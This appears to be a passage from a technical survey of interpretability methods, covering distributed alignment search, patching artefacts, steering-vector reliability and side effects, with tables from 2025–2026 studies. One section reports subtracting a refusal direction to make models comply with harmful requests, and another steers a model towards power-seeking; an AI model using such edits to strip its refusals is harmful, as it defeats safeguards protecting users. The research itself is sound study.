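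The two groups largely agree about the model. In their DAS experiments, Wu and colleagues reached about 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 but only 4% in the MLP block's hidden activation, and they traced the signal mainly to the layer's attention heads. The groups still disagree about what to call the MLP direction. In the two-coordinate example, one could claim that the network stores the feature twice, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with effects on the output that always cancel. Wu and colleagues see such structure as a fact about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the mathematics allows this interpretation but find it implausible, since it would require cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP block on the path. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues' view, because those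 weights never learned the task.

Several checks can help distinguish a variable that the model uses from a pathway that the edit created. Researchers can patch only the part that later components read, patch the entire component, test on new examples and repeat the search with random weights. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where the patched activation carries everything that earlier layers pass on at that position. An edit there may still push directly towards the answer, so the J-lens studies compared swaps of an intermediate concept with swaps of the answer.

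### A flexible enough map can match any algorithm

DAS only rotates activations, so it can miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear form. An obvious remedy is to let a neural network learn the map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the method nearly meaningless. If the researcher may use any invertible map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

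- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation comes from only one input, so a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from the activation. After the researcher replaces the value of one variable, the map can convert the result into an activation that produces the required answer. The map is then performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

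Such maps can also be learned in practice, as Sutter and colleagues showed by training non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of name task. Interchange accuracy was essentially perfect on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The maps also scored well on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. On the equality task, a linear map did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while a non-linear map did almost perfectly at all of them. Where a network appears to store a variable can therefore depend on the type of map.

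Restricting the map to linear functions makes a successful edit somewhat more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only after full training. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

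Testing on new examples requires no such assumption. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that one that works on new inputs can be learned. A randomly initialised network is also a useful baseline, much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

However, using a linear direction and testing it on new examples doesn't rule out an unused pathway. The MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear, and Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names. High interchange accuracy doesn't identify a unique algorithm either. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) as showing that many algorithms can match the same network.

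### Patched activations that ordinary text never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patch produced $(0, 1)$, an activation that no ordinary input gives. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Copying coordinates is certain to stay within the natural activations only if they fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The paper also measures shifts away from natural activations in difference-in-means edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS.

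A shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It is misleading if it activates something that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four coordinates:

- class A consists of $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$;
- class B consists of $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$.

The network outputs class A when any of three hidden units is active. One of them outputs $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is inactive for all four natural activations. Adding the difference in means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first member of class B gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network output class A. The edit therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that is inactive for every natural member of class A.

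Grant and colleagues note that moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations removes the effect. That point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two members of class A, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. Mixtures of real activations can therefore be unnatural too, so this safeguard is less reliable than it seems. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so an edit that looks clean on one set of prompts may have hidden effects on another.

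To reduce the shifts, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of real activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small synthetic network, training on the penalty alone cut the shift along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes absent from training. The penalty is a promising addition to DAS, but Grant and colleagues caution that patching may still activate unused pathways even when the shift is smaller.

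### When an edit really writes a state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used a task in which a genuine edit has a known consequence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, taken from the eight-element mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

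The main test gave the model the correct list of states up to a certain point. At the token for the latest hidden bit, it then edited the residual stream to represent the opposite bit, leaving the token itself unchanged. The edit added a difference in means, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the opposite bit.

Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 3, and an edit changes the internal value to 5 while the text still shows 3. The model should then answer 7 if the next instruction is "add 2", and 10 if it is "double". An edit that only made the model more likely to output "7" would give the wrong answer for "double".

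The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under the $Q_8$ rules and 91% under the $D_8$ rules. Editing other subspaces of the same size had this effect in about 2% of cases. The full effect required editing only one dimension for $Q_8$ and two for $D_8$, out of 3,584. Changing the next move also changed the prediction. The researchers then copied in an activation from a real text where the opposite bit had led to a different next state. Under the $Q_8$ rules, the model applied the current move 80% of the time and repeated the other text's continuation 20% of the time. The main results also held in Mistral-7B. When the model wrote its own list of states under the $D_8$ rules, it followed the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. The effect persisted less under $Q_8$.

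The researchers then tested *function vectors*, a common way to steer a model towards a task. For translation, they gave the model ten example word pairs, then the same words with the pairings shuffled. They identified the attention heads whose outputs best restored translation on the shuffled prompts. To build the function vector, they averaged those heads' outputs on correct prompts and converted the result into a vector they could add to the residual stream.

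In the state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new $Q_8$ examples. Its cosine with the matching state edit was only about 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector did not directly write the state they had found. Its length weakens this evidence. The function-vector edit was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, so its component along the state edit was roughly half as long as the full state edit ($0.254 \times 2.19 \approx 0.56$). That component might account for some of the function vector's success, and removing it and steering with the rest would show how much.

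The evidence from ordinary language tasks is clearer. Shih and colleagues compared function vectors with the activations that correct prompts naturally produce, using 64 new prompts for each model. The table shows how much each edit to the shuffled prompts favoured the right answer. A value of 1 means the edit had the same effect as copying the final token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

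| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answer without restoring the activation that the model reaches when it performs the task normally. However, the one-layer copy changes only the final token, so later layers can still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The copy may have failed because the task information was elsewhere or because later layers had not computed it yet. The experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

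The models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had little effect or made things worse. In Qwen, three other directions built from task prompts worked slightly better than the function vector itself, though a random direction was much weaker. In further tests on four language tasks, subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it removed the task-specific effect, so the effect seemed to depend on the vector staying in the activations.

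Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit writes a state only if later computation uses the new value according to that state's meaning. When the next operation changes, the result must change as the task's update rule predicts. A new answer alone isn't enough, and neither is Llama's sensitivity to one particular direction. Translation has no known update rule, so the function-vector experiments could only test weaker predictions. Arithmetic does, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate results in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model applied the remaining operations to the new number, as the criterion requires.

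## How reliably steering vectors change behaviour

Function vectors are one form of *additive steering*, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The method does not change the model's weights, and a few hundred labelled examples are usually enough to build a vector. Researchers have used it to make models more honest, less prone to flattery or more willing to refuse. It often changes average behaviour as intended, but on individual prompts the same vector can have no effect or the opposite effect.

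### How researchers build and apply a vector

A common recipe, *contrastive activation addition*, needs questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour. To make a model prefer quick rewards, for instance, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter in a chosen layer. If $\Delta_i$ is the first activation minus the second for question $i$, the steering vector is the average over all $n$ questions:

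$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

The steering vector is a difference in means. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its topic largely cancels. Researchers randomise which answer letter stands for the target behaviour, because the letters differ within each pair and would not otherwise cancel.

On a new prompt, the researcher adds $\lambda s$ to the activations at the same layer. A strength of $\lambda = 1$ moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Negative strengths push the model towards the opposite behaviour, and very large strengths ruin the text. Most researchers choose the layer and the strength by trying several values on held-out prompts.

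Researchers also have to decide which tokens to steer. Some change only the last token of the prompt, while others change every token the model generates. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random subset of tokens, using a vector built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. When making the text more fearful or sad, they had to steer about 70% of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. In Gemma-2 2B, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as they steered more tokens. The best steering strength also rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so a strength tuned for one share may be wrong for another.

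### An average can hide many failures

Multiple-choice questions allow a precise measure of a steering vector's effect. Let $m$ be the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Steering should raise $m$. Suppose a vector raises $m$ by 3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest. The average gain is 1.5, so someone who looks only at the average would miss that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on a third of prompts.

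Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also measured the effect on individual prompts, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They defined *steerability* as the slope of $m$ as the strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. For every behaviour, some prompts had a negative slope, and for several behaviours almost half did. The model's willingness to accept a neutral change to its goals was among the most steerable behaviours, while for the preference for quick rewards, the prompts' slopes tended to fall into two separate groups.

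Part of the variation came from the answer format. For some behaviours the vector worked better when the target answer was "A", and for others when it was "B". There was a similar split between "Yes" and "No". Balancing the training examples did not prevent this bias. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and many behaviours had a typical slope near zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets for these behaviours may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that what people call one behaviour may be several in the model.

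They also built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Most vectors that worked well on plain prompts still worked, but usually less well. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a drawback when the goal is to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

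Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions and some with five worked examples, on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500, and applied it at layer 13 with a strength of 1. The vector lowered $m$ on about a third of test prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. No kind of training prompt was clearly best.

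In Braun's longer study, between 29% and 43% of prompts across all behaviours moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of training prompt. For the six most steerable behaviours, the range was 9.5% to 22.5%, and the average gain in $m$ was 2.12 to 3.15. For the six least steerable, about half the prompts moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some kinds of training prompt.

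These percentages measure how often steering moves $m$ in the intended direction, whether or not the model's preferred answer changes. A prompt where $m$ rises from −6 to −4 counts as a success, although the model still prefers the other answer. Similarly, $m$ can fall while the model keeps the right answer, so the share of answers that steering changes from right to wrong could be much lower than a third.

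Vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. Braun concludes that the model's representation of the behaviour limits steering more than the wording of the training prompts does. On individual prompts, though, the effects of two vectors often agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. So if one vector steers the model the wrong way on a prompt, another may still steer it the right way.

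### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Some features of the training activations help predict whether a steering vector will work. One is how well the individual differences $\Delta_i$ agree, which Braun measured by the average cosine between each $\Delta_i$ and the steering vector $s$. Vectors with higher agreement had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way.

The same pattern appears in the lengths of the vectors. When differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and leave a short average. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all differences have the same length $L$, these ratios translate directly into cosines. Averaging $\Delta_i^\top s$ over the questions gives $\lVert s\rVert^2$, so the average cosine is

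$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^\top s}{L\,\lVert s\rVert} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{L}.$$

A ratio of 2 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), and a ratio of 4 to 0.25 (about 76 degrees). So even for the best behaviours, the steering vector is a rough summary of what changes between the two answers. Collecting more examples doesn't fix this, because for most behaviours 150 pairs already gave a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

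The other clue, as mentioned earlier, is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector. If the projected activations have means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and variances $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$, the *discriminability index* is

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

For steerable behaviours the classes formed two tight, separate clusters, and for the others they overlapped.

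Braun checked the result using directions from two trained classifiers. The classes hardly overlapped along these directions, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence about the model, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions many directions can separate that few activations, whatever their labels.

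Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun added every vector at its natural length, so behaviours with poor agreement also received a smaller push. Length is less likely to explain why some prompts moved the wrong way, since a longer vector would normally push them further in that direction.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Over all models, datasets and layers, it correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for a little over half the variance in steerability.

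| Measure | Correlation in each of six models | After removing differences between datasets | After removing differences between layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average cosine with the steering vector | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily a few random dimensions separate the classes) | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

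The ratio helps to choose a layer for a given dataset (third column) and to tell easy datasets from hard ones at a given layer (last column). The steering vector used here is also the plain mean difference, so the length problem may inflate these figures too.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio measures, using artificial activations made from a known concept direction and many overlapping noise directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the directions overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector missed the true direction. The test did not cover concepts that have no true direction, and some real behaviours may be like this.

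### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The scores above concern a single answer token, but people usually steer a model to change longer text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on longer responses from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It has 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The benchmark then tests whether each method can make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

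Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0, while its ordinary average would be 1.33. Each concept had ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the test.

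Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only ReFT-r1, which trains its vector both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely, was competitive with these two. SAE features scored lower than difference-in-means vectors, which need no training. But difference-in-means and similar methods did best at detecting a concept in existing text.

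The weak result for SAEs may have been due as much to the labels as to the features. AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions that language models wrote for SAE features. If a description is wrong, steering with its feature produces the wrong topic and scores zero. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with human data instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic, and looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a particular tag. After filtering out features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They chose each feature's steering strength from 20 candidates, using 15 instructions at a time, whereas AxBench used five.

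With these changes, SAE features from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Random features with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as before. Prompting still scored highest. Its scores also rose, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than the original descriptions.

This only partly restores the case for SAE steering, because the LoRA figure was measured on different concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that matched a tag well. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but it may not contain one for the particular concept someone needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

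In their experiments on random subsets of tokens, Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering beat prompting with a carefully written instruction in five of six combinations of model and task. Classifiers scored the text for toxicity or emotion, and a separate measure tracked fluency. Steering had an easier test than in AxBench, because these scores didn't penalise text that failed to do what the user asked.

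### What happens as the strength increases

Trial and error can find a good steering strength, but it doesn't explain why the effect rises and then falls. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer a theory based on a much simplified language model. The model assigns every context $c$ a vector $h_c$ that can take any value, and computes the token scores as $Wh_c$, with no layers in between. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, each context belongs to one concept, and a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept. Taimeskhanov et al. also assume that the model has learned all the probabilities exactly.

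Adding $\alpha v$, where $v$ is a difference in means, then has a simple effect. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. Scores in this model are log-probabilities up to a constant, so steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the score of each token, and its probability becomes

$$p_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

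Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z').$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. That average rises with $\alpha$ because probability moves to tokens with higher $M$, so nearly every token reaches a peak and then declines. Tokens of the target concept peak later because their $M$ is positive, while the others have zero or negative $M$. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability, and in the limit they have all of it.

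Suppose the target concept is animals and the only tokens are "dog" ($M = 2$), "cat" ($M = 1$) and "car" ($M = 0$).

| Strength $\alpha$ | "dog" | "cat" | "car" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | less than 1% |

"Cat" peaks at 32% when $\alpha$ is 2.25. Between strengths 3 and 5, the total for animals rises only from 87% to almost 100%, while the model loses nearly all its variety and mostly repeats "dog". A useful strength is low enough to avoid this. The peaks depend on $p_0$, which varies with the context, and this is a reason to choose the strength separately for each prompt.

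Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat the limit separately for real transformers, which have normalisation that the simplified model lacks. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ dominates the residual stream. Later layers cannot counter it, because they read a normalised stream and their outputs stay bounded. After the final normalisation only the direction of $v$ is left, and the token scores approach $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$. In this limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Because these scores are finite, the probability need not go to a single token, as it does in the simplified model. If the researcher steers every new token, the model draws each one from the same distribution, whatever it has written so far.

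They tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones, and report that token probabilities rise and fall in practice too. The theory explains well why too much steering ruins text, but not why steering fails on some prompts and not others. In the simplified model, steering changes the score difference between two answers by $\alpha\,(M(y_+) - M(y_-))$, which is the same for every prompt, so it could not produce the prompts Tan and colleagues found where steering pushes behaviour the wrong way. Those must come from what the simplified model leaves out, such as the nonlinear layers between the edit and the output.

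### The choice of training examples

Vectors for the same behaviour can also differ because they come from different datasets. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, suggested building the vector from examples in the model's fine-tuning data, since that data shaped its behaviour. They tested this for refusal on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model but whose fine-tuning data has no known overlap with the datasets in the test.

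For each of seven safety datasets, they computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 16 from 128 requests that the model should refuse and 128 that it should answer. They scaled all vectors to the same length and tried a range of integer strengths, subtracting the vector on harmful requests to make the model comply and adding it on harmless ones to make it refuse. The score is the share of prompts for which at least one strength produced the intended change and kept the text readable, averaged over the two kinds of request.

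| Source of examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of the fine-tuning | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

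These scores look much better than the earlier ones, partly because a prompt counts as a success if *any* steering strength works. Fixing one strength in advance would lower the success rate.

The choice of dataset matters, but the table gives little support to the idea that a model's own fine-tuning data is special. On average, the three datasets from Tülu's fine-tuning beat the other four by 0.066 on Tülu and by 0.090 on Llama, which had not trained on them. Bodin and colleagues also note that the advantage carries over to Llama. Much of the advantage comes from Do-Not-Answer. The two CoCoNot rows are the fairest comparison because they share a source, and there the examples Tülu had trained on did no better. A simpler reading is that some datasets contrast refusal and compliance more cleanly than others.

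Bodin and colleagues tried to guess which examples a model had seen when its fine-tuning data is secret. Several standard scores estimate this from the probability the model assigns to a given response. They pooled the seven datasets and built vectors from the 128 top-ranked examples of each class. On Tülu, this worked slightly better than choosing examples at random in most cases, reaching 0.974 to 0.979 against a random average of 0.966. About 2% of prompts were lost to degenerate text, compared with 3% for random examples.

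On Llama, the same selection made steering worse. Selecting examples by one score, Min-K%++, lowered the success rate to 0.489, against 0.943 for random examples, and raised the share of prompts lost to degenerate text from 4% to 41%. The examples this score ranked lowest gave a much better vector, with a success rate of 0.915 and 4% of prompts lost. Bodin and colleagues think the selection brought the two classes closer together, which fits the earlier finding that poor separation predicts poor steering. All the vectors had the same length, so the failure must come from their direction, and reducing the strength alone would not fix it.

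## Side effects of steering

A steering vector that changes its target behaviour as intended may also have *side effects*, which are unintended changes in other behaviour, whether harmful or not. A vector meant to make a model more truthful might also make its answers longer or its arithmetic worse. Almost any large edit to the residual stream has side effects, so the practical question is how much damage comes with a given change in the target behaviour.

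### How researchers measure side effects

The simplest test is to steer the model and rerun benchmarks unrelated to the target. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this test when choosing the steering strength. For seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj looked for the strength with the largest effect on the target that kept accuracy losses within a limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). On each benchmark, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

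Steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.125 on the old questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The limits on accuracy loss held less well. With a limit of 1 point, Raj found no usable strength in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings still changed the target and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings did both. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may be noise. If steering corrects 2% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2% wrong, the true loss is zero, but the confidence interval still extends to about −1 point.

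Steering that protects some abilities can still harm others. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. One reason may be that a model solves GSM8K problems by writing out several steps, while on the protected benchmarks it only has to choose an answer. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of MMLU in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, because it cannot detect changes in the text a model writes.

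They also found a problem with *perplexity*, the most common automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity is low when a language model can predict the text well, so a steered model that repeats one phrase can score well. The *type-token ratio*, which is the number of different words divided by the total number (0.25 for "tree tree tree tree"), matched judgements of fluency more closely. Macocco and colleagues tested three steering methods on 60 concepts. Whenever steering added a concept to the text, fluency and instruction following got significantly worse, partly because the models repeated themselves.

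Random vectors help separate the effect of a steering vector's direction from general disturbance. Raj compared the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The average effect of each kind on the target behaviour was close to zero, so the steering vector's gain of 0.124 depended on its direction. The comparison covered only the target behaviour, so it does not show whether the lost accuracy also depended on direction.

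### Overlap between concepts

The overlap between concept directions described in the first section may cause some side effects, but it doesn't seem to explain them fully. Raj steered each behaviour and measured the other six, at seven depths in each model. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors only weakly predicted the side effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes.

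This only weakly supports overlap as a cause, but the cosine may be the wrong measure because it compares two writing vectors without accounting for what later components read. The layers in between may also change the vector's effect before it reaches those components.

### Activations pushed off-distribution

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Adding such a large vector may produce an off-distribution activation, which later layers were not trained to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this idea to model how a language model's ability declines as steering strength increases. But it assumes that larger edits move activations further from natural ones and that this causes most of the decline, so its account is not independent evidence for the mechanism.

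A better test is to move the steered activations back towards ones that occur naturally. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* does this with a diffusion model of activations, adding noise to the steered activation and then removing it, a technique taken from image editing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction gave a better combination of concept strength and fluency than steering alone, which suggests that unnatural activations cause some of the damage.

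*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a related result for a model whose layers use a sparse code and keep only its largest entries. These layers can discard unusual components that steering introduces. As steering strength rose, the model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and it reached a higher peak concept score (about 0.23 against 0.18). This evidence is less direct because the two models differ in architecture, and the paper suggests off-distribution activations only as a possible cause of lost fluency.

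### Attention drawn to the wrong tokens

Steering can also make attention heads look at the wrong tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in *query steering*, which adds a vector $r$ to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. The head's score between attending token $i$ and source token $j$ is $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d$ the width of the head. Replacing $q_i$ with $q_i + \lambda r$ gives

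$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The last term is the only change to the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so attention depends only on how this term differs between source tokens $j$ and $m$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\, r^\top (k_j - k_m).$$

Small changes in attention scores can matter because a text contains many unimportant tokens. Suppose one important token has a score of 3 and 20 others each have a score of 0. The important token receives 50% of the attention. If steering raises each of the other 20 scores by 1, the important token's share falls to 27%.

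Luo and colleagues define a head's *focus tokens* as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the head's attention on ordinary tasks. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set averaged fewer than 30. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the rest of the context, and stronger steering moved more. In one mathematics problem, the steered model's output included the false claim that the prompt did not give the cost of a pizza.

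Removing the extra term altogether would also remove the steering, since query steering acts only by changing attention. Even projecting out the directions that accounted for 20% of the variance in the keys eliminated most of the effect. Luo and colleagues therefore target only shifts between focus tokens and other tokens. For a focus token $a$ and another token $b$, they compute

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big].$$

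The expected squared change in the difference between the two scores is $\lambda^2\, r^\top \Sigma\, r/d$. The leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions that contribute most to this change per unit of length. Luo and colleagues take enough of them to cover 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, make them the columns of a matrix $U$, and replace $r$ with $r - UU^\top r$. They do this only in the 20% of heads with the largest $r^\top\Sigma r/\lVert r\rVert^2$.

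| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | Query steering | With projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target: power-seeking (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Target: wealth-seeking (1–4) | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Target: corrigibility (1–4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Target: truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
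| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The projection kept at least 94% of the gain on each target and prevented most of the damage, but accuracy on GSM8K was almost 9 points below the unsteered model's. The projection needs examples of ordinary tasks to estimate $\Sigma$, though 250 were enough to recover much of the lost ability. The damage without projection looks extreme partly because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on the target, regardless of the harm to other abilities. However, the projection also preserved ability much better at the other strengths they tried.

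Longer contexts made the problem worse. Luo and colleagues asked the model to find facts hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of text while steering it to put its answers in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model found 97.8% of the facts without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with the projection. The projection also raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 36.4% to 71.6% at that length, but lowered it slightly at 1,000 tokens, from 88.5% to 84.6%. This test covers one model and one formatting instruction.

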